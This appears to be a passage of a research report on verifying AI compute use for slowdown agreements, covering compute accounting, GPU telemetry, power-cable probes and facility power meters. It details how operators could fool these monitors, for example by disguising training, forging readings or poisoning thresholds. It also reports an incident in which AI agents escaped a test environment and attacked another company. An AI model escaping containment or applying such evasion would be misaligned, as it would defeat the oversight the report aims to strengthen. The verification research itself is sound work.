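Interest in company-wide accounts of computing use grew in late 2026 because of proposals to slow AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down until safety research could catch up. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* refers to joint commitments of this kind as "pacing agreements" and warns that they could break US antitrust law by restricting competition. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a risk-based definition of pacing. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, companies would have incentives to move computing power and staff from that research to other uses, such as serving customers. Checking whether they had done so would require an account of everything a company does with its chips, because a company could use little computing power on one model and a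 lot on other research.

Dean and Larsen's proposal, which they published on November 17, 2026, has four steps: logging, classification, disclosure and outside audit. It starts with a database that covers all the company's computing in GPU-hours. Each entry includes the type of chip and the time window, and the rest depends on the kind of work:

| Work | What else the log contains |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and datasets; the AI agent that started the job; any jobs and agents that the job started |
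| Serving customers | Customer account, model, tokens and conversation transcript; whether any of it feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Internal account, model, tokens and transcript; whether any of it feeds into training; any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring for misuse | Owner, model, tokens and transcript; the work that it monitors |

The database leaves out transcripts if the company has promised not to retain the data.

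The company then converts all its GPU-hours into a common unit, such as H100-hours. The conversion ratio it uses can change the result. Suppose half of a company's chips are an older type that serves customers, and half are a newer type for research. If one new chip counts as two old ones, research takes up 67% of the compute, but if it counts as three, research takes up 75%. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

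Next, staff and AI systems sort the work into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities". Capabilities work is anything that helps make AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. It includes training, experiments with algorithms, preparing data, and internal use of models for these purposes, so generating attempts for a model to learn from doesn't count as ordinary serving. Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard and that there are many edge cases, but they argue that the exact line is less important than making sure nobody can do much capabilities work under another label.

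The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle because machines are spare, broken or in racks not yet in use. In one example, capabilities research takes 64% of the compute, serving customers 19%, idle machines 7%, safeguards 4% and other research 4%. The remaining 2% serves customers but also feeds into training. Capabilities research and that 2% add up to 66%. The same total is 20% in a second example, where the company is slowing down and uses 51% of its compute to serve customers. Both examples are illustrative and don't describe any particular company.

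The company might publish its results every two weeks, along with its method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects labeled as non-capabilities work, chosen at random with weighting by compute. If 10% of the compute with this label really went to capabilities work, the chance that a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabeled project is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If the share were 2%, the chance would be only 45%, but with 26 reports a year, the samples would almost certainly include such a project eventually. Someone would still have to recognize from the description that the project was mislabeled, and no sample can include work that the company left out of the database.

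### How wrong could the accounts be?

Dean and Larsen conclude that their baseline method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They identify seven possible attacks, five between the chips and the database and two between the database and the published figures. They worry most about attacks such as using outside computing power that never enters the accounts and mislabeling capabilities work. Both can happen without an outright lie, since managers with a target to meet may choose the most convenient reading of every unclear case.

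Dean and Larsen argue that additional audit measures could keep the error within about 6% even under this pressure. They have not measured this figure, so it would need a trial at a real company, preferably with a team assigned to cheat, before a government could rely on it.

If they are right, an audit accurate to within 6% could help verify a promise to slow down, but it could not by itself rule out a forbidden training run. It could easily show that a company had cut capabilities work from 66% of its compute to 20%. But a company with as much computing power as the Abilene site, equal to about a million H100s, might be able to hide 6% of it. At 40% utilization, the hidden part would perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks.

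Dean and Larsen also want penalties for false reports. They would first put the accounts in the SB 53 frameworks, then move them to a channel with real legal liability, such as financial disclosures. Chief executives and boards would then have a personal reason to check the numbers. This is probably the easiest improvement to make in the whole proposal, though it wouldn't stop executives willing to lie or employees who deceived them.

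### Testing records that the operator writes

Honest mistakes are the easiest to find. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the estimate from the hardware with the one from the model. Suppose a company's hardware estimate for the 29-day run is 10^26 FLOP. If its model has a trillion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens, the estimate from the model is only about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The company may have overestimated its utilization, restarted the run several times or used half of the chips for something else, and an auditor would have to find out which. But a company that wanted to hide something could choose false numbers that agreed with each other.

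To catch false descriptions, the auditor needs evidence of the work itself. Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a registry of its chips' activities and the verifier checks it. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Re-execution could test some of the entries, but it needs a mutually trusted data center, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They judge that the vast majority of the methods in their report need years of research and development.

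Missing entries are harder to detect because there is nothing to rerun. The auditor has to get a total from another source, such as chip purchases and cloud bills, and check whether the company's log adds up to it. Cloud providers' records would be most useful here, because they would show whether a developer had been billed for more chip-hours than it logged. The comparison fails if the developer rented chips through a company the auditor didn't know about, or owned chips that nobody had registered.

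A log can also be misleading when no person has lied. Holland & Knight recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a restricted test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents' GPU-hours would presumably have appeared in a compute account as part of an ordinary test. Dean and Larsen's log would at least link each job to the agent that started it, but only if the agents could not alter the software the log relies on.

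Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with continuing access similar to an employee's. Instead of waiting for a report every two weeks, they could look up jobs in the company's systems and question the people who ran them. This would make a false account much harder to maintain, because the company would have to deceive people who worked there every day. But the company would still run those systems, and the evaluators might never hear of a separate cluster.

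For a regulated company, these records are worth collecting now because several parties hold copies, employees can report false entries, and courts can punish falsification. But a rival government could control all of these parties and protect the people who falsified the records. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs, under which data centers might have to produce usage logs. Each government would want to keep parts of those logs secret, and every omission would leave some doubt.

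The article compares this with the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each number reflected a political judgment about how much doubt to accept. With AI, the amount of doubt depends partly on whether inspectors can compare the logs with physical measurements that the operator can't rewrite.

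## Can readings from single machines tell training from serving?

If a physical reading from a single accelerator could show whether that accelerator was training or serving a model, a verifier could check the operator's logs without seeing the model or its data. Three studies from 2026 tried this on real hardware, and it worked well, at least on the machines and models tested. It is less clear that the method would work on a whole cluster whose operator wanted to cheat.

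### What the hardware does differently

Each training step runs a forward pass through the model, a backward pass to work out how the weights should change, and an optimizer update that changes them. Serving runs only the forward pass.

The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, as Rahman and Tajdari explain in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Training on a piece of text therefore takes about three times as much computation, and roughly three times as much energy, as running the finished model on it. The 6 in the usual formula for training compute is the sum of about two operations per parameter for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. An operator can spread the energy over a longer period or reduce it by training less, but can't otherwise avoid using it. However, a power meter doesn't measure how many tokens a chip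 processes, so a chip that draws 500 watts could be training on a little text or serving a lot of it.

The optimizer update is easier to recognize. It mostly moves data to and from memory and does little arithmetic, so the chip's power use drops briefly. In ordinary training, this drop recurs at every step. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, the phases differed most clearly in slow fluctuations, below 200 cycles per second.

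The two phases of serving also load the chip differently. Reading the prompt, called prefill, keeps the arithmetic units busy, while generating the answer, called decode, leaves them waiting for memory much of the time. Prefill can look like training. Rahman and Tajdari compared the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in 286 setups that involved no training, and 101 fell within the range for training. A detector therefore can't rely on average readings alone and also has to use how the readings change over time.

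### Two ways to detect training

A verifier could build a classifier by running examples of training and serving on its own chips, labeling the readings, and fitting software that learns to tell them apart. It would then apply the software to readings from the operator's chips. Scher and Thiergart object that the operator may use different chips, software or models from those in the examples, and may also disguise the training. For example, if training normally used 40% of a chip's capacity and serving used 20%, the operator could slow the training down to 20%. This would double the time or the number of chips needed, which a state might accept.

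They suggest a signature check instead. Inspectors get temporary access to the code so they can confirm that a chip is doing permitted work while they record its readings. After that, they no longer need the code, because the monitor compares new readings with the recorded ones and raises an alarm whenever they differ.

A classifier raises an alarm when activity looks like training, while a signature check raises one when activity doesn't look like the declared work. The signature check should be harder to fool, because the operator has to make hidden training look like the serving of a particular model rather than just unlike training. But the reference has to include every permitted activity, and inspectors need to see the code again whenever the operator introduces a new activity. Scher and Thiergart are optimistic about this because a large share of chips will probably serve a small number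 of popular models.

### Nine readings from inside the machine

Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier from nine readings that Nvidia's GPUs already report. These cover how busy the cores and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host machine. They took the readings once a second, which does not measurably slow the work.

They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. They tried to disguise 421 of the 867 training runs as something else. The other 537 runs were serving and non-AI work, such as scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees for each stretch of readings.

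The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on 30-second stretches of readings. It missed 1.1% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the other work as training. Rahman and Tajdari also left each of nine GPU types out of the examples in turn and tested the classifier on the missing type. Its accuracy was above 99% every time.

In the 98.2% test, the examples could include other runs with the same disguise. New disguises were harder to catch. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises, added them to the examples and invented more, until they had 20 families. They then tested the classifier on each family with that family left out of the examples. The average was 92.2%. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of each family that spread training over several GPUs. The two most successful families came from the last round, in which the evader knew exactly how the previous classifier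 worked. The new classifier caught 87% of one and only 43% of the other.

The 43% figure is for a light form of fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of the model, mixed with a lot of serving. This gap is serious for any rule about modifying existing models, but it matters less for a rule about large training runs because, as Gargiulo and Kulp note, this form of fine-tuning limits what the training can change.

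Rahman and Tajdari also measured the power one desktop computer drew at the wall socket. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer used 68–80 watts more than its GPU reported. Some of the disguises raised this difference to 180–230 watts because they gave the computer's main processor a lot of extra work. The GPU's own readings didn't show that extra work, which is a good reason to combine them with an outside meter.

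### Why built-in readings need protected chips

All of these results depend on the readings being genuine. A cloud provider monitoring a customer can reasonably assume they are, because it can keep control of the host machine and the software that collects the readings. But if a verifier is monitoring the owner of the machines, the owner could invent the readings, or replay old readings from permitted work while the chip trains a model, and a better classifier would not help.

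*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) warns that anyone with full control of the host machine can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log of its use.

A verifier could rely on the readings only if the hardware had protections that the operator couldn't remove. Rahman and Tajdari want a protected route from the counters to the monitoring software, and a key in the hardware that signs the readings so that nobody can replace or replay them. The machine would also have to prove that it was running the approved monitoring software, since the operator could otherwise install a version that labels everything as serving. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also recommends signed measurements, which would give a verifier more confidence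 that a report came from the right chip. The counters already exist, but using them to monitor an untrusted owner would require firmware that the owner can't alter and a key that nobody can extract, as Shavit's snapshots do.

Monfared and colleagues try to avoid this problem by having the verifier send the GPU a mathematical puzzle and time the answer. A GPU busy with other work will tend to answer late, and the verifier can check the answer without trusting any of the chip's counters. This can suggest how busy the chip is, but not whether it is training or serving. The researchers describe the results as heuristic indicators, not proof, and solving the puzzles uses power and computing time.

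### A probe on the power cable

A verifier can avoid relying on counters that could be forged by bringing its own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe picks up the magnetic field around the power cables of an H200. The operator's software can change the reading only by changing what the chip does, so the accelerator doesn't need to be tamper-proof. The probe does need protection against tampering, though, and the verifier needs physical access to the machine and probably a continuous presence on site.

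The main dataset has 930 five-second recordings. They cover 17 open models with 4–21 billion parameters, each in training and in serving, and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. A random forest distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when tested only on models excluded from its training data.

The probe took about 10 million measurements a second. Accuracy was still about 95% with 1/256 as many, so cheaper equipment might be good enough.

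The serving recordings contain only prefill; the chip never generated an answer. This makes the test harder in one way, because prefill is the part of serving that looks most like training. But the recordings also leave out much of what a serving chip normally does.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training with four kinds of disguise. They gave the classifier examples of three disguises and tested it on the fourth. For three of the four, it caught at least 99% of the recordings. For the other, a light form of fine-tuning like the one that Rahman and Tajdari had trouble with, it caught 48–88%. Adding a rule that looked for the brief dip during the optimizer update raised this to at least 98%. A fast probe has an advantage here, because a reading taken once a second would probably miss such a short dip. But they designed the rule for this particular disguise, so its success is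 weak evidence that it would work on others.

Disguising training also slows it down. On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp give figures, the three disguises that still trained the whole model cut training speed by 28–56%. If the same were true of the 29-day run on 100,000 chips, it would take between 40 and 66 days. That delay might deter a company racing its competitors, but probably not a government determined to break a treaty.

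### Checking the current against the declared work

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a probe on the same type of chip to test a signature check, and found no earlier test of such a check with an outside sensor. The recordings cover 23.4 hours on one H200. The declared work was prefill, decode and idle time, with a model of 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

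The monitor worked like this:

1. Kimpson fitted software to recordings of the declared work alone, with no examples of training.
2. The software gave each new five-second stretch a score for how unusual it was.
3. Kimpson set a threshold at the score that 5% of a separate set of declared recordings exceeded.
4. The monitor raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive stretches were above the threshold. The stretches overlapped and began one second apart.

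On the test day, Kimpson hid short episodes of training in periods of serving. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that counted, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The typical delay was three seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, so only the other 141 are evidence that the monitor raises new alarms quickly.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The chip spent only about 28 minutes serving, all of it decode. The monitor raised no false alarms in that time, but with so little data, the true rate while serving could be as high as six an hour.

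A classifier that Kimpson fitted on the same chip also caught all 188 episodes, with three false alarms in the 28 minutes of serving. But an operator might not let a verifier collect examples of training on its chips, so Kimpson also built two classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings. The basic version missed all of the hardest case, where training and serving ran side by side on the chip with neither held back. The version that included examples of disguises caught it, but also flagged every stretch of prefill as training. The comparison is not quite fair to Gargiulo and Kulp, because Kimpson processed the signals differently and could not reproduce their accuracy on their own recordings. The results still suggest that a classifier might not transfer well from the verifier's laboratory to the operator's data center.

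The signature check also narrowly caught the hardest case, with a lowest score of 0.658 against a threshold of 0.629. Kimpson calculates that a different sample of recordings could have raised the threshold to 0.641. The tests left out the light fine-tuning that evaded the other detectors, and none of the disguises adapted to the monitor.

An alarm from this monitor doesn't prove that anyone trained a model. When the chip did undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, and it flagged a training run that discarded every update. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

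### How a bad reference blinds the monitor

Kimpson's reference consists of a fitting set, which defines normal work, and a threshold set, which determines how unusual a reading has to be before the monitor reacts. A mistake in either can ruin the check, and some mistakes are much easier to notice than others.

If the inspectors record only decode and forget that the chip is sometimes idle, the monitor treats idle time as a violation. In Kimpson's test, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. Kimpson calls this a loud failure, meaning that the monitor is useless but everyone can tell.

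If the inspectors leave idle time out of the fitting set but include it in the threshold set, idle time gets very high scores because nothing in the fitting set resembles it. These scores push up the threshold, and hidden training then falls below it. In the test, this monitor raised no alarms and missed all 188 episodes. This failure can happen without anyone cheating, and to an inspector who counted only false alarms, the broken monitor would look slightly better than the working one.

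An operator could cause a silent failure on purpose by training a model while the inspectors are recording. The threshold is the score that 5% of the threshold set exceeds, so it rises into the range of training scores once training makes up about 5% of that set. In Kimpson's test, 18 stretches, or 90 seconds of training in about half an hour of recordings, were enough to hide the hardest case completely. If the training is in the fitting set instead, the monitor models it as normal work and later gives similar training a low score.

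The verifier can look for silent failures by running known training on the chip and checking that the monitor reacts. This positive control finds only some faults.

| Fault in the reference | Effect on the monitor | Result of a control with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Catches all 188 hidden episodes | Flags 100% |
| Only decode in both sets | Almost constant alarm when the chip is idle | Not needed, because the fault is obvious |
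| Idle time in the threshold set only | Misses all 188 episodes | Flags 0.17%, so the control exposes the fault |
| Training is 5% of the threshold set | Misses the hardest case | Flags over 99.6%, so the fault stays hidden |
| Training is 7% of the fitting set | Misses similar training | Flags 0%, so the control exposes the fault |

The most worrying fault is the one that stays hidden. Ordinary training looks so different from the declared work that it scores above even the raised threshold, so the control passes and the verifier wrongly concludes that the monitor works. In the last row, the monitor missed ordinary training but flagged all of the light fine-tuning, so a control that used light fine-tuning would not have exposed the fault.

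Kimpson recommends controls that resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training would. This is sensible, but the verifier again has to guess how an operator might disguise its training, which is part of the problem the signature check was supposed to solve.

It would be better to prevent the fault by making sure the operator can't train anything during the recordings. But Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may find it hard to be sure that the code they read is the code that is running. Kimpson points to a similar difficulty in verifying nuclear warheads, where inspectors compare each warhead with a template and first have to establish that the template is genuine. The recordings should also cover several days, because a short reference from a single day flagged 29% of the decode on other days, although the chip was doing the same kind of work.

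So with the outside probe, inspectors still need to know what the chip is doing, but only during a few recording sessions instead of months of monitoring, and they can be in the room for those sessions. That is a large improvement, especially if the operator rarely changes the models it serves.

### From one machine to a cluster

None of the three studies went beyond a single machine. Two used one chip each, and the third, by Rahman and Tajdari, used up to eight GPUs to train models with up to 70 billion parameters. Rahman and Tajdari expect the network traffic between servers to make larger runs easier to recognize. Their success with eight GPUs supports this, but they have not tested it. They also used only Nvidia GPUs, so their results may not apply to Google's TPUs or Huawei's chips.

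Real serving is more varied than the serving in these tests. A chip may answer many users at once, with demand that rises and falls over the day. Rahman and Tajdari list multi-user serving among the gaps in their data. A signature check might need separate reference recordings for every model and every pattern of demand, and Kimpson did not test how quickly that set of recordings would grow.

False alarms would also be too frequent in a large cluster. One every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. The verifier would have to look for simultaneous alarms on many chips, which a large training run should cause. But a one-chip test can't measure how often false alarms would also coincide, for example when the operator updates its serving software on every machine at once.

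A verifier could save money by putting probes on only a random sample of the chips, but the operator can see the probes on the power cables from the start and could keep hidden work away from those chips. Random sampling works well for Shavit's snapshots because the operator doesn't know which chips the inspectors will choose until the training is over. With probes, the verifier would need to cover every chip or move the probes without warning.

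Better tests could settle most of these questions, but they would not be enough when a model is trained on its own attempts at a task. If a chip only generated those attempts, a perfect detector would correctly report that the chip was running a finished version of the model, and the verifier would still not know that the output was being used for training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns more generally that training and serving may become harder to separate as they converge.

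Correctly identifying that a chip is training a model isn't enough for most rules, because a chip fine-tuning a customer's model can look much like one contributing to a 10^26 FLOP training run.

Operators may also object to sensors this close to their chips, since detailed power readings can leak information about the models. Kimpson and colleagues expect realistic agreements will rarely allow such close access to GPUs, and instead look for the rhythm of training in the power supply of a whole data center.

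## Can a power meter on a whole facility detect a training run?

A meter on a building's main power cable measures the combined power use of all the chips inside. A large training run makes thousands of those chips change their power use at the same moment, and the changes add up. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a verifier could recognize training from this combined signal alone. Using only simulated power readings, their detector caught most of the runs that someone tried to hide and nearly all the others.

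### Why the power rises and falls

In every training step, the chips calculate and then exchange their results. A GPU can draw close to its maximum power while calculating and close to its idle power during the exchange, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new type of rack power supply, reports that an H100's power draw drops by 80% within milliseconds. Developers can overlap some of the exchange with the calculation, which leaves less idle time. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) model training with an average drop of about 30%, repeating at 0.5–1.5 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second.

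In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, whose chips draw 70 MW, a 30% drop in power is 21 MW. Swings of this size worry grid engineers because, if they repeat steadily at certain frequencies, they can damage turbine shafts in power stations or set off oscillations in long transmission lines.

Engineers have measured such rhythms at real facilities. Choukse and colleagues found most of the fluctuation between 0.2 and 3 Hz in a power recording from a large training job on H100 racks. Vanfretti (2026) reports that the load itself was cycling at a data center substation on Dominion Energy's grid. The power swings appeared after a line outage and looked like a grid fault until engineers examined longer records. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) gives the frequency of the cycling as about 0.40 Hz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds.

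The rhythm of a training run's power draw is more useful to a verifier than the amount of power. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, the amount doesn't identify even a 10 MW site with 10,000 H100s as an AI facility. The rhythm is also easier to find at a whole facility than on one chip. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on a single A100, an older Nvidia GPU, the rhythm changed the chip's power by only about 0.4%, because a lone chip never has to stop and exchange results with others.

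Serving also makes power fluctuate, but usually without a steady rhythm. In the simulations, serving fluctuated more than training between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, but its fluctuations were spread across that range, while training's were concentrated around one frequency. Serving may also use fewer synchronized servers, which would make its swings smaller, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

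### Why the rhythm drifts

The spectrum of the power readings shows how strongly power fluctuates at each frequency. If every training step took exactly one second, the spectrum would have a sharp peak at 1 Hz. Real steps vary in length, and small random differences between them blur the peak without moving it.

Other changes last longer and move the peak, because one slow component slows the whole run. Kimpson and colleagues cite measurements in which overheating GPUs, busy processors and congested links cut training speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over a day shift training speed by another 1–2%. If the rhythm slows from 1 Hz to 0.8 Hz during a five-minute recording, a spectrum of the full recording shows a low, wide bump instead of a peak.

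### How the detector follows the rhythm

The detector works on short pieces of the recording, in which the rhythm has little time to move, and then links the pieces together:

1. It cuts five minutes of readings into 16-second frames, each overlapping the next by half. This gives 36 frames that start 8 seconds apart.
2. It computes the spectrum of each frame. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies that are 1/16 Hz apart, so there are 23 frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
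3. It compares the strength of each bin with the median bin in the same frame.
4. It looks for the best path through the frames, with one bin per frame, and subtracts points whenever the path changes bins.

The comparison in step 3 is:

L(k, j) = ln [S(k, j) ÷ M(j)]

S(k, j) is the strength of the fluctuation in bin k of frame j, and M(j) is the median strength in that frame. A bin at the median scores 0, and a bin ten times as strong scores about 2.3. Dividing by the median keeps a general rise in fluctuations from looking like a rhythm.

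The score of the whole recording is:

V = (1/N) × max { Σ L(k_j, j) − λ Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| }

Here k_j is the path's bin in frame j. The first sum adds up the strength of the rhythm along the path. The second counts the bins the path moves between frames, and λ is the penalty for each bin, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1. "Max" means the detector uses the path with the highest total. Dividing by N, the number of frames, makes recordings of different lengths comparable.

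Suppose a rhythm ten times as strong as the median moves by two bins. A path that follows it loses 2 points for the move and gains 2.3 in the next frame, so the move raises its score immediately. A jump of three bins raises the score only if the rhythm stays there for at least two frames. Random noise rarely produces strong bins next to each other in frame after frame, so a path through noise will include either weak bins or large penalties.

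The detector can search about 10^49 possible paths with fewer than 20,000 comparisons, because for each bin in each frame it keeps only the best path that ends there. Engineers developed this kind of tracking for sonar, and physicists use it to search for gravitational waves.

Even pure noise has a best path, so the detector needs a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set it so that only 1% of simulated recordings without a large training run exceeded it. The threshold was about 0.91, which means the bins along the path have to be roughly 2.5 times as strong as the median after the penalties. A serving recording they show as an example scored 0.73.

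### Detection rates in the simulations

In the simulated facility, the main training run could use 90% of the AI power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the rest. For comparison, Kimpson and colleagues simulated the same facility with serving in place of the main run.

When the rhythm was steady, the new detector caught all 200 training runs, while a conventional test for a fixed frequency caught 98%. The conventional test caught 59% when the rhythm drifted by a typical 0.1 Hz, and 23% when it drifted by 0.4 Hz. The new detector still caught every run at 0.4 Hz. Its lowest rate was 96%, at a drift of 1.5 Hz, which is extreme for a rhythm that starts between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz.

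Kimpson and colleagues also built an idealized test that used the average spectra of both kinds of recording, which a real verifier would not have. It detected every run, so a better detector could raise the detection rate by at most four percentage points for runs that nobody tries to hide.

### What kind of meter is needed?

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, and each reading can average the power over at most half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. With 20 readings a second, each averaged over a full second, it fell to 32%, because one second covers a whole cycle of a typical run and so the high and low phases average out.

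Two readings a second may not be enough with some meters. A meter normally needs at least two readings per cycle, so at this rate it can properly measure rhythms only up to 1 Hz. Faster rhythms show up at a false, lower frequency, where the detector can still find them. But many instruments filter out fast fluctuations to prevent this effect. With a sharp filter, the verifier would need about 3.4 readings a second.

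The wiring and power supplies between the chips and the meter can also weaken the rhythm. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated a path that removed 90–100% of the fluctuation around 1.0–1.2 Hz, detection fell to 45–63%.

Ordinary monitoring by data centers and utilities can be too slow. Utilities compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5–15 minutes, according to Choukse and colleagues. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data center with 83,000 GB200 GPUs whose monitoring system reads its most important power equipment every three seconds at best. But grid operators already use a suitable instrument, the phasor measurement unit. Many of these units report 30 or 60 times a second, and *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026), from the US national laboratory PNNL, finds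 them highly effective for slow oscillations. As with a probe on a single chip, the verifier would have to own and protect the meter.

The verifier also has to decide how many meters to install. A 100,000-chip run at a site as large as Abilene would use only about a tenth of the computing power, a smaller share than Kimpson and colleagues tested. A verifier could divide up the load by metering each main switchboard. The 150 MW Meta site has five buildings with 12 main switchboards each, so 60 meters could cover it, with about 1,400 GPUs behind each. A large run would probably take up most of the load on some of these switchboards. Sixty meters are also far easier to install and guard than 83,000 probes on individual GPUs.

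### Combining many windows into one decision

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so at a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, an honest operator would trigger about 2.9 false alarms a day on average, or 84 during the 29 days of the example run. An inspector can't treat each of them as a possible violation.

Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows into a single running measure of the evidence. They first compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows without the large run:

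p = (1 + number of those windows that scored at least as high) ÷ 5,001

For each window, the test converts p into a multiplier, e = 1 ÷ (2√p), and multiplies together the multipliers from all the windows so far. It raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

| Score of the window | p | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Typical for serving | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| In the top 1% for serving | 0.01 | 5 |
| Higher than all 5,000 | 0.0002 | 35 |

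Two consecutive windows of the last kind give 35 × 35, or about 1,225, so an obvious training run could set off the alarm after ten minutes. A single odd window during serving has little effect because the ordinary windows around it lower the product again.

When the facility is only doing its declared work, the average multiplier is 1. A theorem in probability then limits the chance that the product ever passes 1,000 to at most 1 in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit. But the theorem assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent. At a real site, one faulty machine whose power draw rises and falls regularly could affect every window for weeks.

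In the simulations, training began when observation began. A verifier who kept a single running product for months would detect training more slowly, because each day of ordinary serving shrinks the product by a factor of about 10^24. After one such day, even an obvious run would take about an hour and a half to trigger the alarm, and after a month, more than a day and a half. A well-hidden run would take much longer.

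The verifier could solve this by starting again every day, but each restart would carry a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. A single meter would then produce about one false alarm every three years, and the 60 meters at a site like Meta's would produce about 22 a year. That rate is probably manageable if an alarm leads to questions rather than penalties.

### What hiding costs

Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the operator knows exactly how the detector works but can't tamper with the meter. They tested eight ways to disguise training, at 46 settings in total. In 43 of these, the detector caught at least 95% of the five-minute windows. The conventional tests were much easier to evade, and one strategy hid 88% of the windows from them without slowing the training.

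The strongest disguise strategy hid 73% of the windows from the new detector, but longer observation made up for much of this. The combined test flagged 44% of the disguised runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. For 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so watching for longer would not have helped.

A more thorough version of the detector adds up the evidence from all possible paths instead of using only the best one. It caught 36% of windows, up from 28%, so the disguise still mostly worked.

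With this strategy, the model learns less from the same amount of computation, though the chips run just as fast. In a small test, the disguised training needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more after Kimpson and colleagues tuned the settings for both kinds of training. With the same penalty, the 29-day run would take 52–56 days.

It's hard to say whether the penalty would be as large in a real run. The test model had 30 million parameters, while the largest models have many thousands of times more. The 13% escape rate is also uncertain. It is an average over runs with randomly chosen rhythms, and the disguise worked much better for some rhythms than for others, so a well-informed operator could probably escape detection more often. Kimpson and colleagues tested the strategies only one at a time, and an operator could combine them.

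### How realistic is the simulated power?

Companies rarely publish detailed power recordings from AI data centers. NASPI (2026), a group that works on measuring power grids, recorded a participant in a webinar Q&A saying that such data are "very hard to come by". Kimpson and colleagues therefore generated their recordings with Ko and Zhu's model of training, whose settings come from published measurements. They added the drift themselves.

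The simulation of serving is less well supported. Ko and Zhu didn't model serving, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own model from descriptions of how serving software works and chose the size of the fluctuations. They made the fluctuations large to make detection harder, but have not compared them with recordings from a real site. The simulation also assumes that the power supplies and wiring normally pass the rhythm on unchanged.

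Cheerla, an independent researcher, reviewed 160 documents on how data centers respond to grid disturbances and found no case in which a fixed model of a specific facility had correctly predicted that facility's response to a new, measured disturbance. Predicting a response is a different task from finding a rhythm in power use, but the result gives some reason for caution because it suggests that engineers still can't simulate the power use of these buildings very reliably.

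Real training steps may also be slower than the model assumes. Choukse and colleagues report power dips at rates from about one a second or more down to one every few tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. In the 29-day example, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, enough to train a trillion-parameter model on about 6.7 million tokens a second. If each step used 32 million tokens, it would take almost five seconds, and the main rhythm of about 0.2 Hz would be below the range the detector searches. A verifier could extend the range but would need frames longer than 16 seconds, which would make a drifting rhythm harder to follow.

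Another difficulty is that the verifier would have to set a threshold for each site. It could do this by recording the facility's power use while no large-scale training is running. But an operator who secretly trained during these recordings could raise the threshold and make the detector less sensitive, as with the single-chip monitor. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the verifier could instead generate artificial comparison data from each recording, but they have not tested how well this works.

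A trial at a real data center would answer many of these questions. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on multiple GPUs with an external meter, but they don't yet have the hardware.

### Other activities with a rhythm

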